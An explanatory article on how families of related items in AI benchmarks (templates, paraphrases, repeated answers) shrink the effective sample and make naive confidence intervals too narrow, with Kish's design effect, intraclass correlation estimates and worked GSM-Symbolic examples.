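# Correlated test items and overstated confidence in AI evaluations

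## What a benchmark score estimates and what its error bar assumes

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run a model on the set, average its scores, and publish the average as a measure of an ability such as mathematical reasoning or coding. Some also publish an error bar to show how much the average could have varied by chance.

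The usual error bar calculation treats every item (one scored question, prompt or task) as a separate piece of evidence. But in many benchmarks, groups of items share a source. Such a group is called an item family, or a cluster in statistics. A thousand maths problems can come from a hundred templates with the names and numbers changed, twenty reading questions can concern the same passage, and a long list of harmful requests can consist of paraphrases of a few. A family of ten items usually carries less information about a model than ten unrelated items would. Counting all ten as separate evidence then makes the error bar too short, at least for the claims people most often want to make with the score.

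### From item scores to an error bar

In the simplest kind of scoring, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model that gets 800 of 1,000 items right has a mean score of 0.8, or 80%. On a different 1,000 items of the same kind, the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation of the item scores, which describes how spread out the data are, not how precise their mean is (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*).

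For right-or-wrong scores the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean score and $n$ the number of items. With 80% correct on 1,000 items this gives $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/1000}\approx 0.0126$, about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so here it is 80% plus or minus about 2.5 points, or 77.5% to 82.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives this formula along with a general one for items that earn partial credit.

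If someone repeated the evaluation many times with new items and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true value. Statisticians call this share the coverage. When the standard error is too small, the coverage drops, and readers can't tell from the chart.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, observes that AI labs that show error bars mostly draw them one standard error long on each side, often without a label. Such a bar has a coverage of about 68%. In the example, it would run from 78.7% to 81.3%, and a reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the score twice as precise as it is. Doubling the bar's length fixes this problem but not the one caused by related items, which make the standard error itself wrong.

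### Why the items have to be independent

Two items are independent if, given the model's overall accuracy, knowing the result on one doesn't help predict the result on the other. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy has just solved a problem about Anna, who buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. If the next item is an unrelated problem about train timetables, the chance of a right answer may still be about 80%. A problem about Omar, who buys 5 boxes of 8 pens, is not independent of Anna's, because the model's chance of solving it is well above 80% if it solved Anna's and well below 80% if it didn't.

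The formula needs independence because it relies on luck cancelling out. The variance of a mean score (the square of its standard error) has two ingredients, the variance of each item's score and the covariance of every pair of items, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)\Big)$$

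If the items are independent, every covariance is zero, so only the first sum remains and the variance of the mean is the variance of one item divided by $n$. Without that assumption, the second sum must be included too. With 1,000 items, the first sum has 1,000 variances and the second has 999,000 covariances (counting each pair in both orders).

If the 1,000 items are built from 100 templates with ten variants each, only 9,000 of the 999,000 covariances, under 1%, are between items in the same family. Yet in the extreme case, where a model always gets all ten variants of a template right or all ten wrong, those 9,000 terms multiply the variance by ten. The 1,000 results then amount to 100 independent observations. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/100}$, which is 4.0 points instead of 1.3, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 7.8 points instead of 2.5. Real item families fall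 between that extreme and full independence. Statisticians call the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the score the design effect.

Many evaluators compute the error bar with the bootstrap instead of the formula. A program redraws items at random from the benchmark thousands of times and records how much the average varies. A bootstrap that redraws items one by one also treats them as independent, and Miller points out that related questions violate its assumptions, as they do the formula's.

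### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The right standard error is 1.3 points or something nearer 4.0, depending on what the 80% estimates. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark is taken to represent.

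Benchmark accuracy is uncertain even when the model is tested on every item, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Miller therefore splits each item's score into the model's long-run success rate on that item and a random remainder that changes between attempts. The variance of the mean score also has two parts, one from which items are in the set, since some are harder than others, and one from randomness between attempts.

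Miller works through a case in which success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Random variation between attempts at the same question then accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the choice of questions accounts for one third. Asking every question many times and averaging the answers shrinks the first part towards zero, but only new questions can reduce the second. An evaluator can therefore measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as the computing budget allows, but needs more questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty in generalized accuracy.

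This split also explains why dependence between items matters so little for benchmark accuracy. The model gets Anna's pencils and Omar's pens right or wrong together because they are about equally hard for it, and their success rates already reflect that shared difficulty. Once the items are fixed, their success rates are fixed too and cannot vary together. Only the luck of each attempt varies, and if the model answers every item in a separate run, that luck is independent across items, except perhaps when a server fault spoils a whole batch of answers. For generalized accuracy, the families are also drawn at random, so another set of 100 templates would have brought different difficulties, each shared by ten items.

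NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows how much the choice between the two targets can matter even without any families. The study covered 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it included uncertainty from the choice of items, which is fixed for that target. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator could correctly report that one model beat the other on these questions without having good evidence that it would do so on similar ones. The study also used mixed models, regressions that estimate a difficulty for every question, which narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

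The ordinary formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy only if the items are independent draws from the wider population. Items generated from the same template don't meet this condition because they are not independent of one another.

Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the three benchmarks, show how variance splits between items and attempts. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models' results on the penguin task varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than their results on "Formal Fallacies". For a single model with right-or-wrong scores, less variance between attempts must mean more variance between questions at a given accuracy, because the two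 add up to the same total. The 83% on the penguin task is therefore a more precise estimate of accuracy on those particular questions than of accuracy on similar questions.

In the example of 1,000 items from 100 templates, anyone can check the 80% score on those items by running the model again. The claim that the model solves 80% of school mathematics problems also covers problems from templates that were never written, and the evidence for it is the model's record on the benchmark's 100 templates. Suppose the makers generate 50 variants per template instead of ten. The benchmark grows to 5,000 items and the naive standard error, which treats all items as independent, falls from 1.3 points to 0.6, although the number of templates is still 100.

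Hardly anyone reads a mathematics score out of interest in the benchmark's particular problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls the items of a benchmark "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set". But Miller describes this wider population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and benchmark makers rarely draw from anything like it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used only random sampling. A strict evaluator could conclude that benchmark accuracy is the only honest thing to report, which is a coherent position and suits a contest on a fixed set of problems. For readers who want to generalize, a sample chosen by convenience may also bias the score, and no standard error measures bias. The interval for generalized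 accuracy is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the lack of random sampling does not justify using the shorter one.

The label on a published error bar seldom makes clear which of the two accuracies the bar refers to. Arawjo quotes a label that Anthropic attached to recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and complains that it leaves unclear what the company computed. Read literally, the label describes a procedure that redraws the answers and keeps the problems fixed. The resulting bar would show uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, and a reader who took it for uncertainty about the model's ability would be misled even if no two problems shared a source.

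### Clark's fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in a 1973 critique of the statistics used in language research. In his title he called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers commit it when they analyse the words in an experiment as a fixed effect, which treats them as the only words of interest, and then claim a result about language in general. Analysing the words as a random effect instead treats them as a sample that could have come out differently.

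Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier author. Suppose people are equally good at some task, such as spelling, with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Both results would hold up with new participants if the words stayed the same, because the differences came from the choice of words. Testing more people can't average out that error. Similarly, in a benchmark built from templates, adding more variants of the same templates can't average out the error from the choice of templates.

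In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that tests accounting for random variation in only the people or only the words could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. *The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) argues that psychologists still routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few do the same for the stimuli and tasks they clearly want to generalize over.

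Ball and colleagues extended the point to language models by testing OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches, using 500 new lists for each condition. For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, with the request otherwise nearly unchanged, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. Both changes were much larger than the margin of error of about 4.4 points that the usual formula gives for the 48.2%.

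The margin of error matters more here than the counting scores themselves, since GPT-4 is long out of date. The 500 lists were independent draws, so plus or minus 4.4 points is a fair margin for that wording and that pair of words. But if the score is meant to estimate how well GPT-4 counts in general, all 500 items belong to one family, because they share a single wording and a single pair. Ball and colleagues conclude that the conventional margin is only a lower bound in such a case. A better margin is hard to get from that condition alone, because one family isn't enough to estimate how much families differ.

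GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) is a real case of the example with 100 templates and 50 variants each. Its 5,000 problems derive from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, found that they did worse on the variants than on the originals, and took this as a sign of limited reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites Clark's fallacy and reanalyses the comparison for 20 of the models. The reanalysis lets difficulty vary by template and bootstraps by resampling whole templates. Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

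That does not show that the other twelve models avoided a drop. Each model answered only 100 original questions, and a score near 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points even before accounting for the variants, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. The reanalysis casts doubt on the precision that 5,000 items seem to give.

### How many benchmark papers test anything

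Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, according to a review by Bean and colleagues. The figure is now widely repeated, including by Arawjo. The reviewers searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts read and coded the papers that qualified.

The paper describes the 16.0% figure in two ways. In the results, it is the share of papers that "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", while in the later recommendations it is the share that did any statistical testing. The first description would also count a paper that reported error bars but ran no tests. Coding the papers also involved judgement, and when two reviewers separately coded 46 of them, agreement across all the questions was moderate. The figure is therefore no more precise than "about one in six". It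 also leaves out the reports that AI companies publish outside conferences, and Arawjo has lately seen more error bars from developers than before.

The review did not record how many of those papers allowed for related items, so the share in this collection that did is at most 16%. Many more of the benchmarks could contain families of related items. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of the benchmarks used synthetic examples to increase their size, and such examples often start from a template or an existing question.

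## How correlation within families shrinks the effective sample

The precision a benchmark loses by having families of related items depends on the size of the families and how strongly scores within a family are correlated. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish combined these two factors in a short formula for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. The formula applies equally well to ten variants of a maths template, provided the score estimates generalized accuracy.

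### The variance of a sum

Suppose a benchmark has $k$ families of $m$ items each, so $n=km$ items in all, and every item score has variance $\sigma^2$. Two items from the same family have correlation $\rho$, and so covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, while items from different families have covariance zero. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, use these assumptions to justify formally what Kish had proposed on intuition.

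The variance of the sum of all scores is the total of every variance and every covariance. There are $n$ variances. Each item has $m-1$ relatives, so $n(m-1)$ covariances differ from zero, counting each pair in both orders:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)=n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=n\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The mean is the sum divided by $n$, and its variance is the variance of the sum divided by $n^2$:

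$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the items were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the bracket is the design effect, which Kish defined as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling. The standard error grows only with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), where the families are texts by the same writer, gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes a confidence interval about 22.5% longer.

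Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when $\rho=0$ and $k$, one observation per family, when $\rho=1$. Because $\rho$ is multiplied by $m-1$, even a weak correlation shrinks the effective sample considerably when families are large. For $\rho=0.1$, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. With families of 25, the effective sample is 29% of the nominal sample.

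The correlation doesn't have to be the same for every pair. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that the result still holds if $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs, as long as the items share one success rate. The formula therefore still applies to a family in which two variants are near copies and the others differ more. The assumption that different families are unrelated matters more, because the formula doesn't correct for a cause that affects all of them.

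### Where ρ comes from

The score of item $i$ in family $f$ is a sum of three parts:

$$s_{fi}=\mu+a_f+e_{fi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's generalized accuracy, $a_f$ is how much easier or harder family $f$ is than average, and $e_{fi}$ is everything else. If $a_f$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ (between families) and $e_{fi}$ has variance $\sigma_w^2$ (within families), the intraclass correlation is

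$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

This share of the variance is also the correlation between the scores of two items in the same family. The two scores share only $a_f$, so their covariance is $\sigma_b^2$, and each has variance $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$. R. A. Fisher introduced the measure to study how closely siblings resemble each other, according to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*.

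At 80% accuracy, a right-or-wrong score has a total variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If $\rho=0.3$, the templates' success rates have a variance of 0.048, or a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If $\rho=0.74$, the standard deviation is 34 points. With an average of 80%, a spread that large is possible only if the model nearly always solves most templates and nearly always fails a minority.

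The leftover part $e_{fi}$ mixes real differences between variants with the luck of a single attempt. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much rewording a question changes the result, splits variance the same way, with the reworded versions of a question forming a family. The model answered each version only once, so the effect of wording can't be separated from luck, and the paper treats its figure for wording as an upper bound. The design effect doesn't require separating the two, but $\rho$ must come from the same kind of scores as the evaluation uses, because averaging several attempts per item removes some of the luck and so raises $\rho$.

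### Estimating ρ from a table of scores

The usual method is a one-way analysis of variance, which needs only the item scores and a label saying which family each item belongs to. The calculation starts with two mean squares, one for the spread of the family averages $\bar s_f$ and one for the spread of items around their own family's average:

$$MS_B=\frac{m}{k-1}\sum_f(\bar s_f-\bar s)^2,\qquad MS_W=\frac{1}{k(m-1)}\sum_f\sum_i(s_{fi}-\bar s_f)^2$$

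It would be a mistake to take the variance of the family averages as $\sigma_b^2$ directly. Averages of ten items differ somewhat even when all templates are equally hard. In expectation $MS_W$ equals $\sigma_w^2$ and $MS_B$ equals $\sigma_w^2+m\sigma_b^2$, so subtracting one from the other and dividing by $m$ isolates $\sigma_b^2$. Putting both parts into the definition of $\rho$ gives

$$\hat\rho=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(m-1)\,MS_W}$$

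Suppose the 1,000 items from 100 templates give $MS_B=0.592$ and $MS_W=0.112$. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is $(0.592-0.112)/10=0.048$, the total variance is $0.048+0.112=0.160$, and $\hat\rho$ is 0.30. When families differ in size, a slightly adjusted average size replaces $m$. The estimate can be negative if the family means hardly differ, and Bay and Yearick advise setting it to zero in that case.

Medical researchers use the same estimator for patients who share a clinic or a neighbourhood. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases* cites evidence that it performs well for both binary and continuous outcomes. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives a different intraclass correlation for binary data, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\pi^2/3)$, where $\sigma_b^2$ comes from a logistic regression and measures differences in log-odds. This value is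 normally larger than the correlation between two right-or-wrong scores, so it shouldn't be used in the design effect.

An estimate of $\rho$ from few families is noisy. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly estimated $\rho$ for the GSM-Symbolic templates, using 15 of the original questions each time. For average accuracy, 90% of the estimates lay between 0.66 and 0.85. For whether the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, 90% lay between 0.00 and 0.61, a range so wide that a single estimate is nearly uninformative.

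The estimate of $\rho$ also goes wrong if it pools families from groups that the study means to compare, because the difference between the groups is then counted as variance between families. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The overall $\rho$ of 0.258 gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses carry about as much information as 407 independent ones. But when the paper compares two groups of prompts, it estimates $\rho$ within each group. In one comparison of languages, the pooled design effect was 5.35 and the correct one was 3.83.

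### The reliability of a family average

Statistical software often prints a second intraclass correlation beside the first, and the two are easy to confuse. The second is the reliability of a family average. If someone wrote ten new variants of every template, it would be the correlation between the old template averages and the new ones:

$$\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B}=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, the reliability of a template's ten-variant average is $0.48/0.592=0.81$, although the correlation between two single items is 0.30. Averaging ten variants removes most of the random variation, so template averages are reproducible even when single items are not. Using 0.81 in Kish's formula would give a design effect of 8.3 and an effective sample of 120, but the correct values, from 0.30, are 3.7 and 270.

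The gap between the reliability of a family's average score and the single-item $\rho$ is wider in large families. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, turns 118 expert rules into multiple-choice questions, with about 45 questions per rule. At that family size, a reliability of 0.9 corresponds to a single-item $\rho$ of only 0.17. The design effect is then 8.3, so roughly 5,300 questions give about as much information as 640 independent ones. Using 0.9 as $\rho$ by mistake gives a design effect of 40.6 and an effective sample of about 130. This error makes the interval too wide, which is safer than too narrow, but an intraclass correlation near 0.9 from large families is still worth checking before using it to compute an error bar.

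### How often the reported interval misses

For 1,000 right-or-wrong items from 100 templates at 80% accuracy, the formulas give the following.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.4 | 69% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 131 | 3.5 | 52% |
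| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 46% |

The last column follows from the shape of the normal distribution. A naive interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors to each side. The actual standard error is longer by the square root of the design effect (DE), so the interval reaches only $1.96/\sqrt{\text{DE}}$ actual standard errors. The share of the normal distribution within that distance of its centre is

$$\text{coverage}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{\text{DE}}}\right)-1$$

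where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\rho=0.3$ the interval misses the true value 31% of the time, and at $\rho=0.74$ it misses 48% of the time. The label on the chart promises 5%.

Qiu had a small open mathematics model answer GSM-Symbolic problems, then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems from the results and counted how often the naive interval contained the score for the whole pool. Coverage was 69% with five variants from each of 20 templates and 51% with ten variants from each of ten templates. The formula with $\rho=0.74$ predicts 68% and 52%. The naive intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 with ten.

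The prediction was less accurate for two variants from each of 50 templates, at 86% against a measured 92%. Fifty templates are a sizeable part of Qiu's pool, and sampling a large part of a pool produces less sampling variation than the formula assumes.

That 0.74 describes scores averaged over 16 attempts per problem. It is too high for an evaluation with one attempt per item, because single answers depend more on luck. The size of the difference depends on the model's accuracy, but we can bound it. Qiu's naive standard error of about 3.4 points for 100 problems implies a variance between templates of roughly 0.085, and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer can't exceed 0.25. The single-answer $\rho$ for that model must therefore lie between about 0.3 and 0.74. The table's rows for those two values give a fair range for a template benchmark of this kind, though another model would have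 its own $\rho$.

An effective sample size describes little beyond the variance of a mean score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that using an effective size of 270 in an exact binomial formula, as if it were a count of real trials, gives only a first approximation. The beta-binomial distribution is a more principled choice. In that model, each family's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution, and the items in the family then succeed or fail at that rate.

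### Why more variants soon stop helping

As $m$ grows with the number of families fixed, the effective sample approaches a ceiling:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{k}{\rho}$$

One hundred templates with $\rho=0.3$ can never be worth more than 333 independent items, however many variants each has. Ten variants each give 270, or 81% of the ceiling. (This matches the reliability of a family average because dividing $n_{\text{eff}}$ by $k/\rho$ gives the same expression.) With $\rho=0.74$, the ceiling is 135 and ten variants reach 131. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten variants per template at this $\rho$ lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, while the naive standard error falls by 29%.

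Bay and Yearick put a value on each additional member of a family. In units of one independent item, the $m$-th is worth about

$$\frac{1-\rho}{[1+(m-1)\rho]^2}$$

With $\rho=0.1$ the tenth member adds about a quarter of an item and the hundredth less than a hundredth.

The ceiling also shows up when an evaluator asks how many variants a target precision requires. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people rating model answers, solves the formula for the nominal sample size. If each family is to be worth $t$ independent items, it needs

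$$m=\frac{t(1-\rho)}{1-t\rho}$$

members, and the number goes to infinity as $t\rho$ approaches 1. For 100 templates with $\rho=0.3$, an effective sample of 300 takes 21 variants per template and 320 takes 56. No number of variants gets to 340.

If a benchmark maker ignores this correlation and generates 50 variants per template, as in GSM-Symbolic, the reported interval becomes less trustworthy. At $\rho=0.3$, the actual standard error falls only from 2.4 points to 2.2, while the naive one falls by more than half, so the naive interval's coverage drops from 69% to 38%. The same number of items, 5,000, drawn from 500 templates with ten variants each would be worth 1,351 independent items and have an actual standard error of 1.1 points.

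### Families of different sizes

Real families are rarely equal. A family with $m_f$ items contributes $m_f(m_f-1)$ covariances, so repeating the derivation with different sizes gives

$$\text{DE}=1+\rho\left(\frac{\sum_f m_f^2}{n}-1\right)$$

Gabler and colleagues derive a more general version for surveys that weight some answers more than others, and it reduces to this one when all items count equally. The term $\sum m_f^2/n$ is the average, taken over items, of the size of each item's family. It is at least as large as the average family size because larger families contain more items and so count more in the average.

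*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* calls the plain average family size a reasonable approximation, which is true when families are similar in size. Suppose instead that 1,000 items come from ten families of 55 and 90 families of five. The plain average is still ten, which with $\rho=0.3$ gives a design effect of 3.7 and an effective sample of 270. But the squared family sizes sum to 32,500, of which the ten large families account for 30,250. Dividing that sum by the 1,000 items shows that the average item belongs to a family of 32.5, so the design effect is 10.45 and the effective sample is 96.

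Large families shrink the effective sample so much because the sum squares each family's size. Doubling a family's size doubles its weight in the score and quadruples its contribution to the sum. In this example, an evaluator could delete 50 items from each of the ten large families, leaving half the data (500 items in 100 families of five), and the effective sample would be 227, more than twice that of the full set.

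Evaluators can get that gain without discarding any items by averaging within each family first and then across the family averages, which gives an effective sample of about 234. However, this score weights every family equally, so it estimates the same thing as the plain average only if large families are neither easier nor harder than small ones. Evaluators should decide which of the two scores they want before looking at the results.

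### Many answers to one question

The simplest family is a single question that a model answers $K$ times. All members have identical wording and differ only in the luck of each attempt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for the variance of the average over $n$ questions. If success rates on the questions have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_q^2}{nK}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}$$

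Setting $\rho=\sigma_q^2/[\mu(1-\mu)]$ turns this into Kish's formula with families of size $K$.

In Miller's example, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\sigma_q^2$ is $1/12$ and the total variance of a single answer is $1/4$, so $\rho$ is $1/3$. Two answers per question are then equivalent to 1.5 independent answers, four to 2, and six to 2.25. This effective number approaches 3 as more answers are added. Miller warns against calculating one standard error from all the pooled answers, since that treats every repeat as a new question.

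Bay and Yearick found an even lower ceiling in published logs of two Llama 3 models answering school and competition mathematics problems, with up to 10,000 answers per problem. The estimates of $\rho$ ran from 0.41 to 0.61, so any number of answers to one problem is worth at most 1.6 to 2.5 independent answers. With $\rho$ near 0.5, 256 answers per problem are worth about two, and a confidence interval that treats all 256 as independent is about eleven times too narrow.

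They also tested whether attempts depend on one another beyond the effect of problem difficulty. In a separate log, another model answered 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After they accounted for each problem's success rate, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. The ceiling therefore comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems, and it limits only generalized accuracy. Bay and Yearick's advice to stop after about two answers per problem and use the remaining attempts on new problems is good for estimating general ability, but not for measuring benchmark accuracy.

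Repeated answers add even less information when the model's answers vary little. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a value survey, gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each 30 or 50 times, at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next word. The median $\rho$ was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but their effective sample size was only 214 to 296, about one per scenario.

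A model's repeated verdicts can be strongly correlated even at a temperature that leaves room for chance. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, whether an answer matched a reference. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation among repeated verdicts, $\rho$, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. Across all the data, at the median $\rho$, a standard error that treated the ten verdicts as independent was too small by a factor of about 2.7.

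Many evaluations combine both kinds of family, with several answers to each of several variants of each template. The variance then has three layers:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{km}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{kmK}$$

for differences between templates, between variants of a template, and between attempts at a variant. Qiu's predictions use this structure with extra terms for finite pools. Suppose that in the example with $\rho=0.3$ half of the total variance of 0.16 is luck between attempts. The standard error is 2.4 points with one attempt per item. Unlimited attempts would bring it down to 2.3, and doubling the number of templates, still with one attempt per item, would bring it down to 1.7.

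## Templates and paraphrase families

The size of ρ depends on how a benchmark maker turns one source into many items. Changing a question's details but not its wording produces a template family, while rewording it without changing the details produces a paraphrase family. Models tend to pass or fail items in the same family together, but the strength of this tendency varies widely across benchmarks and models.

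### How a template produces items

A template is a fixed text with slots. The template for Anna's pencils might be "[Name] buys [x] boxes of [y] pencils and gives [z] pencils away. How many are left?" The maker lists the allowed values for each slot and writes a formula for the answer, in this case $xy-z$. A program then fills the slots at random and computes the answer, so making a thousand more items takes almost no extra work.

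GSM-Symbolic produced its 5,000 problems this way. *VAR-MATH* (2025), another mathematics benchmark, computes the answer to each variant of a template from one general solution. Outside mathematics, *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, uses 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates, or about 58 per template. Safety benchmarks also draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

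### Why variants pass or fail together

Every variant of the pencil problem requires multiplying and then subtracting. A model that solves the version about Anna can usually solve the version about Omar. If a model misreads "gives away" as "receives", it will add instead of subtracting in most of the variants.

Variants of a template also share any trap in its fixed text, such as an altered detail in a familiar riddle, even when the names change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people, estimates that in 8% of wrong answers the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different.

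Models sometimes answer from a question's wording without working through the details. *DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance benchmark, tested for this by reversing the comparison signs in its questions, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and adding the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model on the main benchmark, still chose the old answer 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" on more than 24% of the questions. If a model answers from the general look of a rule, changing the details makes little difference, and the questions from that rule are nearly copies of one another.

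Variants also share any mistake in the answer key. If the maker of the pencil template wrongly writes $xy+z$, a model that reasons correctly fails the entire family. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues removed a whole family if its original prompt, or at least two of its variants, had a flaw such as ambiguous text or a wrong reference answer. Of the 251 families that reached this check, 115 failed it. Few benchmark makers describe such a strict audit, and families with a wrong key probably remain in many published sets.

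### The same 100 problems from fewer templates

The full results of Qiu's GSM-Symbolic experiment show how shared templates affect a score. Each test had 100 problems, and the model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted each problem 16 times. All tests had the same mix of difficulty levels and differed only in the number of templates.

| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
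|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The naive interval has about the same width in all four designs because its formula uses only the spread of the 100 problem scores, which is much the same whether the problems come from 100 templates or from ten. The same model's scores on two ten-template tests would typically differ by about 13 points (9.2 times the square root of two), but an evaluator who saw only the naive interval would expect a difference of about 5. The 99% in the first row exceeds the nominal 95% because 100 templates are a large share of the pool.

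The ρ of 0.74 from the previous section covers all difficulty levels together. Qiu also calculated ρ separately for each level and got values from 0.74 to 0.84. More lenient scoring weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of the 16 attempts is right, the standard deviation still rises from 2.3 points with 100 templates to 5.7 with ten.

Templates can be related to each other. GSM-Symbolic also has two harder versions with extra clauses, so the 250 templates in Qiu's pool derive from only 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates within each difficulty level into two parts, one for estimating ρ and one for checking the estimate. But most of the original questions behind the first part also had templates in the second part, at another level. When Qiu divided by original question instead, ρ barely changed for average accuracy (from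 0.73 to 0.74) but fell from 0.42 to 0.28 for the lenient scoring. The new first part also contained fewer questions, which may explain some of that fall. When a benchmark has several templates per original question, it is safer to define families by original question.

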